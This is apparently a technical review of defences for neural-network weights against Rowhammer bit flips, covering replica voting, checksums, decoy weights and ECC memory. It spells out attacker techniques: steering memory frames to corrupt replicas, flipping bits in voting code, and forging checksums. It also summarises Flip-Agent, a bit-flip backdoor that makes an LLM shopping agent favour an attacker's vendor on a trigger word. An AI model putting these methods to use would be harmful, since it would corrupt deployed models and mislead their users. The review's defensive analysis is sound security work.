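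Rajagede and colleagues tested their system on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for running models on devices. They simulated random faults that heat or radiation might cause, not deliberate attacks, at rates from 0.1 to 10 flips per million bits. The timing results are more convincing than simulated ones because they come from real hardware, but each result is an average over only ten trials. A failure that occurs in 5% of trials has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. The deadline tests counted any answer that arrived on time, whether or not it was correct.

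NAPER can repair any number of flips in a layer as long as they all fall in only one of the first model, the second model or the sums. The repair fails if flips occur in two of these, even if they affect unrelated weights, because the checksums show which layer is damaged but not which weight. A bitwise vote fails only if the same bit flips in two replicas.

That difference is large when flips are scattered. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels and 3 × 3 kernels has 36,864 weights, or about 1.2 million bits in FP32. At 0.1 flips per million bits, the chance that at least two of NAPER's three blocks are damaged in this layer is about 3.4%. At 10 per million, each block has about 12 flips on average, so all three are almost certain to be damaged, and the repair can work only if something keeps the flips within one block. At the same rate, a bitwise vote on three identical copies of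 the layer would leave a wrong bit only about 0.04% of the time.

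## What if the attacker knows about the copies?

An attacker who knows how selective replication works could flip parameters that have no copies, flip the same bit in two replicas, or damage the code and addresses that the vote depends on. The 32-flip test by Abumandour used random flips, so it did not cover these targeted attacks.

### Weights without copies

Copies of the 32-bit tensors do not protect against a white-box attacker who searches the INT8 weights for bits to attack. Abumandour therefore suggests that the defender run the same search first and protect the bits it finds.

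Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, tested a defence much like this one. Their attack, Flip-Agent, flips up to 50 bits in a language model that shops online, so that the model recommends the attacker's chosen vendor whenever a request contains a trigger word. They assumed an ideal defender who knew which bits the attack rated most critical and could make them impossible to flip. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded when a request contained the trigger.

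| Model | No bits barred | 50 barred | 75 barred | 100 barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| AgentLM-7B | 99.2% | 98.1% | 97.5% | 95.2% |
| AgentLM-13B | 94.4% | 92.6% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 92.6% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 90.5% |

The attacker's whole budget was 50 bits, so barring 50 bits would have defeated an attack that kept to its original list. The search must have found other bits that worked almost as well. Even the drop with 100 barred bits, between 2.1 and 4.9 percentage points, may be partly noise, because repeated runs varied by up to about 5%.

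This is a problem for a defender who plans to run one search and protect only the weights it finds, but protecting a longer list might still work. Protecting 100 INT8 weights takes only 600 bytes, including their addresses. Galil and colleagues had much better results when they protected 1% of the weights in image classifiers, which would be 80 million weights in an eight-billion-weight model. For a model of that size, a defender probably needs to protect somewhere between 100 and 80 million weights, and the number may differ if the attacker wants one particular wrong answer instead of general failure.

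A white-box attacker is also limited to the bits that can physically flip in the memory. In the memory that Abumandour and colleagues simulated, where at most 10 bits per million could flip, progressive bit search never reduced a network to chance accuracy. It selects all its target bits before checking which cells can flip. DeepHammer searches only among flippable bits, and it successfully flipped the ones it chose. This kind of attack is harder to defend against because the most harmful flippable bits depend on the attacker's map of a particular memory chip, which the defender can't predict when searching for harmful bits before deployment.

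The distinction between white-box and semi-black-box attackers is also less clear than the thesis suggests, because an attack called B3FA uses Rowhammer itself to recover part of a model's weights. In the same simulations, Abumandour and colleagues gave B3FA 90% of the weight bits, and the flips it made still never reduced a model's accuracy by as much as 10%. Leaked weights don't seem to be a serious danger yet, at least when the attacker is limited to B3FA's method of choosing bits.

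### Steering a redundant code to the wrong value

Deep Neural Lesion, the sign-flipping attack, got past DeepNcode, a defence based on redundancy. DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer string of bits, called a codeword. Valid codewords differ from each other in several bits, so if a flip damages one, the decoder can replace it with the nearest valid codeword.

The decoder recovers the correct weight as long as the damaged string stays closer to the original codeword than to any other. Galil and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the list of codewords but can see the decoded values. The attacker looks for the nearest codeword that decodes to a weight of the opposite sign, and flips bits until the decoder outputs that weight instead of the original.

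Galil and colleagues did not bypass majority voting, which they consider robust because an attacker has to corrupt most of the replicas at once. But voting has the same weakness in a simpler form. Three replicas of a bit form the codeword 000 or 111, and flipping two of the bits makes the vote choose the wrong one. The attacker only has to discover where the replicas are, not a secret list.

The other two defences that Deep Neural Lesion defeated don't use redundancy. One multiplies every stored weight by a constant c and divides by c before use, which shrinks errors that add to a weight. A sign flip survives the division unchanged:

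−cw / c = −w.

The other defence stores each weight as a single bit. Against progressive bit search, this raised the average number of flips needed on ResNet-20 from 28 to 541, according to Abumandour and colleagues. But on a one-bit version of ResNet-18, five flips chosen by Deep Neural Lesion removed 90% of the accuracy. The networks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a defence that does well against one attack can do badly against another.

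### Weak cells and matching flips

The formula for voting errors treats flips in different replicas as independent, but Rowhammer flips come from a fixed set of weak cells, and each cell normally flips in only one direction. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) reports 5,490,033 flippable bits, found while preparing an attack on language models. They were split almost evenly between 2,736,537 that flipped from 0 to 1 and 2,753,496 that flipped from 1 to 0.

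Guo and colleagues used a PC with two 4 GB DDR3 modules and also tested an 8 GB DDR4 module, but they don't say how much memory their count of flippable bits covers. If it covers 8 GB, or about 68.7 billion bits, 80 bits per million were flippable. Only about half of those could flip at any one time, because a cell must also hold the right value to flip. The resulting rate of 40 per million is close to the median of 33 in the survey of DDR4 modules, which counted actual flips in random data. It is one twenty-fifth of the 1,000 per million that Abumandour uses to compare three replicas with five. If the count covers only 1 GB, the rate rises from 40 to about 320 per million.

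At a fault rate of 40 per million, the formula that assumes independent faults predicts a wrong vote for about one bit in 200 million. An attacker who chooses where the replicas are stored can cause wrong votes far more often.

To do this, the attacker first hammers memory that belongs to the attacker's own program and records which frames (4 KiB blocks of physical memory) contain weak cells, and where. Linux gives out recently freed frames first, so by freeing chosen frames just before the victim loads its model, the attacker can influence which ones the victim receives. Abumandour and colleagues estimate the chance of being able to flip r exact bits on r different pages as

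(1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r,

where p is the share of bits that can flip and m is the number of frames the attacker has examined. The formula gives each page an equal share of the frames and requires at least one suitable frame for every page.

They derived it for attacks on unprotected weights, but it also applies to replicas on separate pages. To make the vote choose the wrong value for one particular bit, the attacker has to flip two exact bits if there are three replicas, and three if there are five. With 1 GiB of examined memory, or 262,144 frames, the chances are:

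| Flips per million bits | No copies | Three replicas | Five replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (lowest in the survey) | 2.8% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
| 33 (median) | over 99.9% | 97% | 84% |
| 2,065 (highest) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For random flips on the median module, the earlier estimate was a less than one in a million chance that any of 200 fragile bits would be wrong. An attacker with full control over placement can corrupt a single chosen bit 97% of the time, and increasing the number of replicas to five hardly helps. Even in the lowest row, protection is limited because the attacker can use any fragile bit. If DS-CNN has about 6,000 fragile bits, on average one would have a usable pair of frames.

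Voting still makes the attack harder. With three replicas, the attacker has to flip each chosen bit in two of them. Corrupting two bits therefore takes four exact flips, which lowers the chance of success on the median module to 61%. Corrupting four bits takes eight exact flips, which lowers the chance to about 4%. Both flips of a given bit also have to happen between two consecutive votes, which is hardest against a model that runs continuously.

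These figures also assume that the attacker can put any page on any frame. Abumandour and colleagues couldn't do that on their desktop PC, because the operating system randomised the layout of the program's memory at every start. Over 40 trial loads, the pages holding ResNet-18's biases appeared at 79 different positions in the order in which the program received its frames. The attack on unprotected tensors still worked because it could use a flip in any of them. An attacker who needs two particular pages on two particular frames would often miss, and the vote would repair most of the stray flips. On a PC like this one, the risk is therefore lower than the figures in the table, but it is probably closer to them on a small device that loads everything at the same addresses each time.

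### Replicas that fail together

The operating system can also place replicas where they share a weakness, without any effort by the attacker. The two cases below are inferences from how memory works, and Abumandour did not test either.

If a program allocates its replicas one after another, they may end up in the same memory row. DS-CNN's three replicas take 6.9 KB, which fits in an 8 KiB row. An attacker could then disturb all three by hammering the rows on either side, and cause matching flips before the next vote without switching targets. ResNet-50's protected region is too large for this, since each replica fills about 14 rows.

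Memory deduplication could cause a worse failure. Some operating systems save space by finding pages with identical contents and keeping one physical copy for all the programs that use them. If a program writes to the shared page, the system first makes a separate copy. Abumandour says attackers can use this feature to move a victim's data onto vulnerable memory, but that it isn't on by default and many systems turn it off.

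If each replica fills its own pages with the same data in the same positions, deduplication could merge all three into a single physical copy. One flip would then change every replica, and the vote would be unanimous for the wrong value. The system wouldn't separate the pages again, because it does that only when a program writes to them, and a Rowhammer flip is not a write by a program. Giving each replica its own pages makes this failure possible, although it otherwise seems like a sensible precaution.

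A program can prevent the merging by storing each replica in a different form. For example, it could exclusive-or each replica with a different fixed bit pattern and undo this when reading, which takes one logic operation per value.

Storing one of the three replicas with all its bits inverted also helps on modules where nearly all flips go from 1 to 0. Flips in that direction can corrupt the same bit in the two ordinary replicas, but not in an ordinary replica and the inverted one, so only one pair is vulnerable instead of three. On memory like that profiled by Guo and colleagues, where flips are evenly split between the two directions, inversion would not change the odds.

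### The voting code and the addresses

An attacker who disables the vote doesn't need matching flips. Abumandour and colleagues describe two attacks on code that show disabling the vote is a realistic aim. FrameFlip changes bits in the library that a model's software uses for matrix arithmetic, and the attacker doesn't need to know the model's structure or parameters. The other attack changes bits in the executable files that some compilers produce from neural networks. Each attack requires flipping one specific bit, which is almost certain to be possible on the median module, according to the formula above.

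The voting code may also be easier to find than the replicas. Pages that a program loads directly from a file have the same contents in the same order every time, so an attacker who can read the file can identify each page despite a randomised memory layout. Earlier attacks used this to locate the parameters in a model file. The same method should work on the file that contains the code.

Some flips in that code would crash the program, but others could be hard to notice. Suppose a flip changes the instruction that finds the second replica, so that the program reads the first replica twice. The program works normally until the attacker flips a bit in the first replica. The wrong value then gets two votes out of three, and the repair step copies it over the intact third replica.

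If a bit flips in a replica's stored address, the repair step can overwrite healthy data, just as it can after a flip in the address list for individual weights. The program should therefore check that an address lies within the memory set aside for replicas before writing to it. It should also stop and reload if a whole replica suddenly stops matching the others, since scattered flips are unlikely to cause that.

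BitShield, a defence from 2025, protects compiled models against bit flips. Abumandour and colleagues point out that it covers only the executables that neural-network compilers produce, and that many operators instead run their models in general-purpose software such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or llama.cpp. BitShield would also not cover the modified TensorFlow Lite Micro in the thesis, because that program reads a model file and carries out the model's operations one by one.

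Keeping the voting code out of DRAM is a more general solution. Many small devices run their programs directly from flash memory, which Rowhammer can't affect. Abumandour also considers keeping the sensitive parameters in secure memory on the processor chip, which would remove the need for copies. The objections are that such memory is complicated to build, differs between devices, creates a single point of failure and is hard to update when new threats appear. Leaving DRAM also doesn't rule out every kind of attack, since other researchers have used a laser to cause faults in on-chip memory.

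### Making aimed flips harder

Adding more copies is the easiest remedy, but it mainly helps against random bit flips. Going from three copies to five doubles the extra storage but, on the median memory module, barely hinders an attacker who controls where data is placed in memory.

Hiding where the copies line up should work better. The program could start each extra copy at a random position within a page, chosen again at every load. A page has 1,024 possible positions for a 4-byte value, so a pair of weak cells that the attacker selected in advance would hit the same parameter only about once in 1,024 loads. This takes up to 4 KiB of padding per copy, which for two copies is up to 14% of the size of DS-CNN and 0.03% of the size of ResNet-50.

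Two existing defences, HammerDodger and ObfusBFA, move parameters around during operation. Abumandour and colleagues argue that this doesn't stop their attack, which can use any flip in the high-precision tensors. Moving the parameters could still be effective when combined with voting, because it would scatter the attacker's aimed flips, and voting repairs scattered flips well. The combination is untested, and it depends on keeping the positions secret from an attacker who may be able to read some of the memory through Rowhammer.

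Changes to the operating system could stop the attacker from choosing frames. Linux could reuse freed frames in a random order, though Abumandour and colleagues expect this to fragment memory and slow the system down. Stronger designs physically separate the memory of different programs. One of them, Citadel, adds 7.2% to memory use on average and should block all Rowhammer attacks between programs. The replicas would then only need to protect against accidental faults.

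Abumandour suggests voting in hardware, which could place the replicas at random locations and would also take the voting code out of memory, but warns that this could be too complex for small devices. Hardware voting would also give up the method's main practical advantage, that it runs on existing hardware.

For a small device, the best defenses to try first seem to be placing the replicas at random positions and using a different bit pattern for each. Neither needs new hardware or a change to the operating system, and the extra storage would matter only for the smallest models.

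### What an adaptive test should include

Abumandour and colleagues' test of DeepDyve is a useful precedent. DeepDyve's design assumes that its second, smaller model stays intact. They flipped 20 bits in each of the two models, and the share of inputs on which the defence behaved consistently fell from 84% to 1%. A comparable test of selective replication would give the attacker the program's source code and include:

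- **Realistic weak cells.** The test should use maps of real modules, or simulated maps that cover the range in the DDR4 survey, with a fixed direction for each cell.
- **Aimed flips in the replicas.** The attacker should choose frames to produce matching flips, both with and without a randomised memory layout. The test should also run with memory deduplication switched on.
- **A search of the unprotected weights.** The search should skip every protected bit, consider only bits that the memory can flip, and start again whenever the defender extends the list.
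- **Flips in the voting code and addresses.** Crashes and silent errors need separate counts, because a crash at least tells the operator that something is wrong.
- **A realistic schedule.** Flips should arrive over time while the program votes and repairs, at several intervals between inputs, since an attacker has more time to complete a pair when the model is idle.

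## Can a checksum replace the extra copies?

With three replicas, a vote both detects that a parameter has changed and supplies its correct value. A checksum only detects the change, but it takes far less space. The program computes a short value from a block of parameters and stores it. Later it repeats the calculation, and a different result means the block has changed. The program can then reload the correct values from disk, or do without them by setting the damaged weights to zero or forcing a value back into its normal range.

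This division of labour makes most sense for the 8-bit weights, which take up too much room to copy in full.

### A two-bit checksum

In *RADAR* (2021), Li, Rakin and colleagues designed a checksum to catch the bit flips that progressive bit search makes most often. They ran the search 100 times on each of two INT8 networks, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight. Most of the weights were between −32 and 32, so the flips turned small values into large ones. A checksum that reliably detects top-bit flips will therefore catch most of the flips in this attack, even if it often misses flips in other bits.

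RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups and adds up the weights in each group. From the sum M, it keeps two bits, called the group's signature:

S_A = ⌊M / 256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M / 128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. A top-bit flip changes a weight by 128, so it always changes S_B. Two top-bit flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B.

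Suppose a group contains the four weights 5, −12, 30 and 9.

| Top bit flipped in | Weights now | Sum | S_A | S_B | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5, −12, 30, 9 | 32 | 0 | 0 | |
| 5 | −123, −12, 30, 9 | −96 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 and 30 | −123, −12, −98, 9 | −224 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 5 and −12 | −123, 116, 30, 9 | 32 | 0 | 0 | no |

In the last row, one weight falls by 128 and the other rises by 128, so the sum stays at 32. Keeping more bits of the sum wouldn't help detect these changes.

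To make such pairs hard to aim, Li and colleagues use interleaving, which builds each group from weights that lie far apart in memory, at a secret spacing. The program also uses a secret 16-bit key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add. If it subtracts the −12, the sum starts at 56, and the pair of flips that previously went undetected takes it to −200, which changes S_A. The key doesn't remove the weakness, because two flips in the same direction now cancel if the program adds one weight and subtracts the other. An attacker who doesn't know the key has about an even chance of escaping detection with a pair of top-bit flips in one group.

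Flips in lower bits are harder to detect. A flip in the second-highest bit changes the sum by 64, which alters the signature only half the time. Li and colleagues found that an attacker limited to this bit needed about 30 flips to damage ResNet-20 as much as ten top-bit flips did. They suggest adding a third signature bit, based on M / 64, to catch these flips.

The bit flips a checksum can detect depend heavily on its divisor. *SANAI* (2026) describes two ways of storing check bits inside the weights, which takes no extra storage. One detected every flip in the second-highest bit and half of those in the bit below it, but none in the top bit. Its check value repeats every 128 steps, and flipping the top bit changes the weight by exactly 128, so the check value stays the same. The paper's preferred design uses an error-correcting code and detects any single flip.

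RADAR stores two bits for each group of weights, so smaller groups need more storage. Groups of eight add 3.1% to the size of an INT8 model's weights, and groups of 512 add 0.05%. Li and colleagues used groups of eight for ResNet-20, which took 8.2 KB, and groups of 512 for ResNet-18, which took 5.6 KB. On ResNet-18, the check detected an average of about 9.6 out of ten bit flips. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum for files and network messages, would have needed 36.4 KB and about five times as much computing time.

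In simulation, RADAR added 5.27% to ResNet-20's running time and 1.83% to ResNet-18's. The paper also reports an overhead of less than 1%, but that figure is for ResNet-18 without interleaving. The detection rate of 9.6 out of ten depends on interleaving.

### Zeroing the damaged group

When a signature doesn't match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero. This needs no clean copy and takes almost no time. It works because most weights are close to zero. In the example, zeroing the group leaves every weight within 30 of its original value, while the flip changed one by 128.

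| Model | Group size | Accuracy before attack | After ten flips | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracy on ResNet-18 recovers to above 69%, but the highest figure in the detailed results for ten flips is 66.33%. Losing nine percentage points is much better than guessing, but a successful vote among the extra copies loses no accuracy.

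The losses from zeroing also add up, because each detected flip zeroes another group and the weights stay at zero until the program reloads the model. An attacker who knew the grouping could flip one bit in each of the most important groups, and the defence would then zero the other 511 weights in each.

Resetting only the suspicious weights would do less harm. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes hardware counters that locate a damaged layer by tracking the statistics of each layer's outputs. The system then looks for weights unusually many standard deviations from the layer's average and moves them back towards normal values. Accuracy recovered almost fully in convolutional networks and vision transformers, but only partly in deep language models.

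### Hashing a layer and reloading it

A program that can reload the model doesn't need to know which weight changed, so one checksum can cover a whole layer. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, use a Pearson hash, which processes a layer one byte at a time and keeps a running 8-bit value h:

h_i = T(h_(i−1) XOR x_i).

Here x_i is the next weight, and T is a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. T never gives the same output for two different inputs, so a change to a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, a later change has a 1 in 256 chance of cancelling an earlier one. The defender feeds the weights into the hash in a secret order so that an attacker can't arrange a cancellation.

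HASHTAG checks only the layers that seem most likely to come under attack. It gives each parameter p a score of

(p × g)²,

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to p, and ranks each layer by the average of its five highest scores. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran progressive bit search 50 times on each of six image classifiers. Checking one layer was enough to detect every attack on VGG11 and AlexNet, while MobileNetV2 needed five. Each layer takes 257 bytes, 256 for the table and one for the hash. On a small computer with a GPU, the checks added less than 1% to running time. There are no false alarms from intact layers, because unchanged weights always produce the same hash.

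These attacks didn't try to avoid the checked layers, even though the paper assumes the attacker knows which ones they are. The defence checked two of ResNet-18's 21 layers. *NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) ran the search on ResNet-20 with three batches of images, and no single layer received a flip in every run. An attacker who skips two layers probably still has plenty of good targets.

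Hashing every layer would close this gap without taking much storage. The layers can share one table, so ResNet-18 would need only 277 bytes. The main drawback is the time the check takes, since the processor has to read every weight.

*ModelShield*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, checks every layer quickly on a GPU. It runs the check after the model finishes but before releasing the answer. With voting, a bit can flip between the vote and the computation. Checking afterwards avoids that problem because a flip that affected the answer is still there when the check runs. An attacker can't easily undo the flip, since a weak cell normally flips in only one direction.

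The first version used SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, and the check took 1.7 times as long as running ResNet-20 itself. For VGG-11, it took 7.8 times as long. Guo and colleagues switched to xxHash, a much faster function that doesn't offer the same protection against deliberate forgery. They also split each layer into chunks. Hashing n blocks in sequence takes n − 1 steps, but if the GPU hashes c chunks at the same time and then hashes the results together, the number of steps in sequence falls to

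(n/c − 1) + (c − 1).

This is smallest when c = √n. A layer of 10,000 blocks, split into 100 chunks, takes 198 steps instead of 9,999.

With both changes, the check added 0.12% to ResNet-20's running time and 1.76% to VGG-11's. The paper reports 0.10% for MobileNetV2, but the correct figure from its measured times is 0.97% (0.19 milliseconds for the check and 19.51 for the model).

### Where the checksums and clean copies are

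An attacker might also change the stored checksum to match the damaged weights. ModelShield keeps its hashes in ordinary memory, next to the weights. Its designers argue that forging a hash would require many exact flips in both directions, but the cells in any one memory row all flip the same way. This argument is reasonable for a 64-bit hash but not for a two-bit signature. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) points out that one more flip, in the checksum itself, can defeat RADAR. To rule this out, Li and colleagues assume that the signatures are in secure memory on the processor chip, which some small devices don't have.

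A bit flip in a stored checksum can also do harm, even when the weights are intact. RADAR would set a group of intact weights to zero, and a program that relies on reloading would stop unnecessarily.

Larger models take longer to reload. If flash storage delivers 20 MB per second, reloading ResNet-50's 26 MB takes 1.3 seconds, while DS-CNN's 56 KB takes about three milliseconds. The program then has to run the input again. Because each layer has its own hash, the program can identify the damaged layer and reload only that one, which would shorten the pause.

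Reloading the parameters from disk may not remove the error. Abumandour notes that most operating systems keep recently used file pages in DRAM, so a program that reads the model file again may get a cached copy instead of the one on disk. If the bit flipped in that cached page, the reload brings the error back. The program should therefore make the system discard the cached pages and check the new copy's hash before using it. It should also load the parameters into different physical memory, because the same weak cells can flip again.

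Even with these precautions, an attacker can keep the program waiting for reloads, as with two replicas. This is better than giving wrong answers, but a device that has to respond continuously would still be unusable.

### Decoy weights

NeuroPots reduces the number of weights to check by influencing which ones an attacker chooses. Progressive bit search favours weights for which the loss has a steep slope. The slope for a weight is the output of the neuron feeding into it, multiplied by an error term from later layers. If the defender increases a neuron's output, the slopes for all its outgoing weights tend to grow, and the search is more likely to pick them. Liu and colleagues call the neurons with increased output honey neurons and their outgoing weights honey weights.

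NeuroPots runs checksums only on the honey weights and restores any damaged ones from a backup in a protected area of the processor. Honey weights make up about 0.5% of the weights in ResNet-34. Detection and repair took 99 KB for a 22 MB model, or 0.45%, and added 0.69 milliseconds to a running time of 14 milliseconds, or 4.9%. NeuroPots still keeps extra copies, but one per honey weight is enough because the checksum shows which version is damaged.

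The decoys work only if the attacker's search is drawn to them, so they don't work against random flips or against an attacker who knows where the decoys are and avoids them. Liu and colleagues call the second case an oracle attacker and don't try to restore accuracy there, because the attacker can bypass the defence completely. The defender also has to modify the model to create the decoys, either by retraining it briefly or by using a quicker method that needs only a little test data.

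RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots focus on the 8-bit weights, and Abumandour and colleagues object that this leaves the high-precision tensors uncovered. A scheme that hashes bytes can easily include these tensors, since a 32-bit bias is just four more bytes. Repairing a bias by zeroing it would be riskier than zeroing a weight, because there is less reason to expect a bias to be close to zero.

### Range checks

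Among the checks, Abumandour's range check for FP32 models needs the least storage. It stores only the smallest and largest parameter values, which take eight bytes for the whole model. In AutoEncoder, 30.61% of the parameters had a bit that would halve the model's accuracy if flipped. The check reduced this share to 0.33%, and in DS-CNN it reduced the share from 50.57% to 2.30%. The check slowed the models by 2.46% on average, and the slowdown grew with model size.

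The check can often restore the exact value without a copy by resetting the top exponent bit, on the assumption that this is the bit that flipped. If 0.5 becomes 1.7 × 10^38, resetting that bit gives 0.5 again. The check can miss smaller changes. For example, flipping one exponent bit in 0.05 multiplies it by 16, and the result, 0.8, is probably within the model's normal range.

The program also has to handle NaN values, which can appear when the top exponent bit flips in a number between 1 and 2. Checking whether NaN is above the maximum or below the minimum always returns false, so a test for out-of-range values written that way would miss it. The program should instead check whether the value is inside the range and treat a false result as a fault.

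Abumandour also tried separate ranges for each tensor. This lowered DS-CNN's share of vulnerable parameters from 2.30% to 1.5%, but made little difference to the less fragile models. It also gives the attacker more stored ranges to target.

Range checking catches few faults in INT8 weights, because quantisation scales them to fill most of the available range. If a layer's weights run from −127 to 127, the only 8-bit value outside the range is −128. A bit flip that turns 5 into −123 passes the check because −123 is also a valid weight.

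The 32-bit biases of a quantised model, however, use only a small part of their range. With the scale of 0.0005 from the earlier examples, biases between −2 and 2 are stored as integers between −4,000 and 4,000. In two's complement, the top 20 bits of these integers are all the same, so if one of them flips, the program can find and correct it without a copy. This would save the few kilobytes that the copies take, but flips in the other 12 bits would go undetected, and the largest of them would change the bias by about 1. The method follows from the number format but is untested.

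### Checking the answers instead of the parameters

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) uses a small second network to check whether a fault has changed the main network's answer. The second network's only input is the scores that the main network gives to each class. In one example, a bit flip made a digit classifier misclassify a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the class "6" normally gets the lowest score, but here it got one of the highest, so the pattern of scores didn't fit the answer.

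The supervising network was trained and tested on five image classifiers with random single-bit faults, like those caused by radiation. It increased the number of parameters by 0.32% to 1.13% and correctly judged whether a classifier's answer was right in 89.7% to 96.4% of cases. It missed 4.6% to 8.6% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 2.6% to 12.0% of correct ones.

Cano-Páez and colleagues recommend reloading the parameters and running the input again after an alarm. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, a camera that processes ten images per second would reload its model about every four seconds. It would make more sense to run a hash check after each alarm and reload only if the hash has changed. The false-alarm rates were measured only on images that the undamaged model classified correctly, so they could be different on ordinary images.

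ESupNNet doesn't need access to the parameters or changes to the main network. But its designers didn't test it against attackers, and its own parameters are also in memory. DeepDyve, which also relies on a second network, failed when Abumandour and colleagues flipped bits in both networks.

None of the parameter checks protects the program's code. Chen, Yuan and colleagues report in *BitShield* that their defence for compiled models stopped all the attacks on code in their tests and cut the success rate of attacks on weights from 96.24% to 7.48%. It added about 2% overhead. Average accuracy after the attacks on weights was still only 54.10% with the defence, compared with 10.95% without it.

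### Choosing between copies and checksums

The table compares three replicas of the 32-bit tensors with the main alternatives. The storage figures are for different models, so they show only the rough scale.

| Defence | Extra storage | Value after repair | Pause for repair | Separate clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three replicas | 0.7% to 8.2% of the model | exact | no | not needed |
| RADAR | 0.05% to 3.1% of the weights | zero | no | not needed |
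| HASHTAG | 257 bytes per checked layer | exact | reload | whole model |
| ModelShield | 8 bytes per layer | exact | reload | whole model |
| NeuroPots | 0.45% of ResNet-34 | exact, for decoys only | under a millisecond | decoy weights, in secure memory |
| FP32 range check | 8 bytes | exact if the top exponent bit flipped | no | not needed |
| ESupNNet | 0.3% to 1.1% more parameters | exact | reload | whole model |

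For the 32-bit tensors of a quantised model, a checksum saves too little storage to justify the pause. Replacing the two extra copies with hashes would free less than 5 KB in DS-CNN and about 220 KB in ResNet-50. If the device can tolerate a short interruption and has a reliable copy on flash, hashing is still a reasonable choice, particularly for a model small enough to reload in a few milliseconds.

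For the 8-bit weights, however, checksums take far less storage than extra copies. One hash per layer covers all the weights of a network like ResNet-18 in less than a kilobyte, while two full copies would add 200% to the weights' storage.

The two methods would probably work best together, with votes on the 32-bit tensors and hashes on everything else. Random flips in the most fragile tensors would cause no interruption. An attacker who searches the 8-bit weights could force a reload but would struggle to corrupt an answer unnoticed. A device that can't stop could check smaller groups of weights, as RADAR does, and zero the damaged groups while it reloads the correct weights in the background.

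## Can error-correcting codes do it with less memory?

Two extra copies take 128 bits for every 64 bits of data. An error-correcting code (ECC) can repair one flipped bit in a 64-bit word with eight extra bits, because it stores the results of a few overlapping checks instead of the data. But a code that small can repair only one flipped bit per word, and codes that repair a dozen take almost as much memory as the two copies.

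### How a code finds the flipped bit

A parity bit makes the number of 1s in a group of bits even. If one bit in the group flips, the number becomes odd, which reveals the damage but not its position. A Hamming code finds the position by using several overlapping groups.

For example, a 4-bit weight of 5 is 0101 in binary. The code stores it as 0100101, with the data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and the parity bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. A flip in position 3 would change the weight to −3 and make two of the three parity checks fail.

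| Check | Positions | Bits as stored | Bits after the flip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | fails |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | fails |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | passes |

The failed checks' numbers add up to 1 + 2 = 3, which is the position of the flipped bit, so the program flips that bit back. This works because each position belongs to exactly those checks whose numbers add up to it. Position 6, for example, is in checks 2 and 4.

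If position 5 flips as well, checks 2 and 4 fail, which points to position 6. Flipping that bit to repair it turns the weight into −5, with three wrong data bits instead of two. One more parity bit, covering the whole string, prevents this mistake. After two flips, some checks fail but the total number of 1s is still even, which can't happen after a single flip. The program can then detect the damage but can't repair it.

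A code with r numbered checks can distinguish 2^r − 1 positions. A 64-bit word therefore needs seven checks, enough for 127 positions, plus the overall parity bit. Server memory has long used such a code, with eight check bits for every 64 data bits. The code adds 12.5% to storage, corrects one flip per word and detects two. DDR5 server modules have eight check bits for every 32 data bits, which doubles the overhead to 25%.

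### ECC memory and Rowhammer

Three flips in one word can get past the server code without an alarm. The number of 1s is then odd, as it is after a single flip, so the memory controller may flip a fourth bit as the repair and pass the word on as correct. Some sets of three flips point to a position that doesn't exist, and the controller then reports an error. Some sets of four flips turn one valid word into another and pass every check.

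How often an attacker finds three weak cells in one word depends on the module. If weak cells are scattered at random, 1 GiB of memory with the median rate in the survey of DDR4 modules (33 per million bits) would have about 370 words with two weak cells, and a one in four chance of having any word with three. At the highest rate in the survey (2,065 per million), the same amount of memory would have about 60,000 words with at least three.

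While searching for weak cells, an attacker has to avoid double flips, since an error that the controller detects but can't repair usually stops the machine. ECCploit, a 2019 attack on servers with DDR3 memory, avoided them by timing reads. A read takes measurably longer when the controller has to correct the word, so the attacker could find weak cells one at a time and flip several together only at the end. In 2025, the ECC.fail attack showed that Rowhammer also works against Intel servers with DDR4 ECC memory.

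DDR5 chips have a second code built in, even in modules for ordinary PCs. It corrects single errors before the data leaves the chip, but it doesn't report them, so the operating system gets no warning that someone is hammering a row. This code didn't stop the Phoenix attack.

ECC memory would still make attacks on a model much harder. In an attack like the desktop test by Abumandour and colleagues, nearly every flip on a typical module would be the only one in its memory word, so server ECC would repair it. But few small devices have ECC modules. Some memory controllers can instead store check bits in a reserved part of ordinary memory, but this requires extra memory accesses. Intel's version slows games and video editing by up to 25%.

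### Re-encoding each weight

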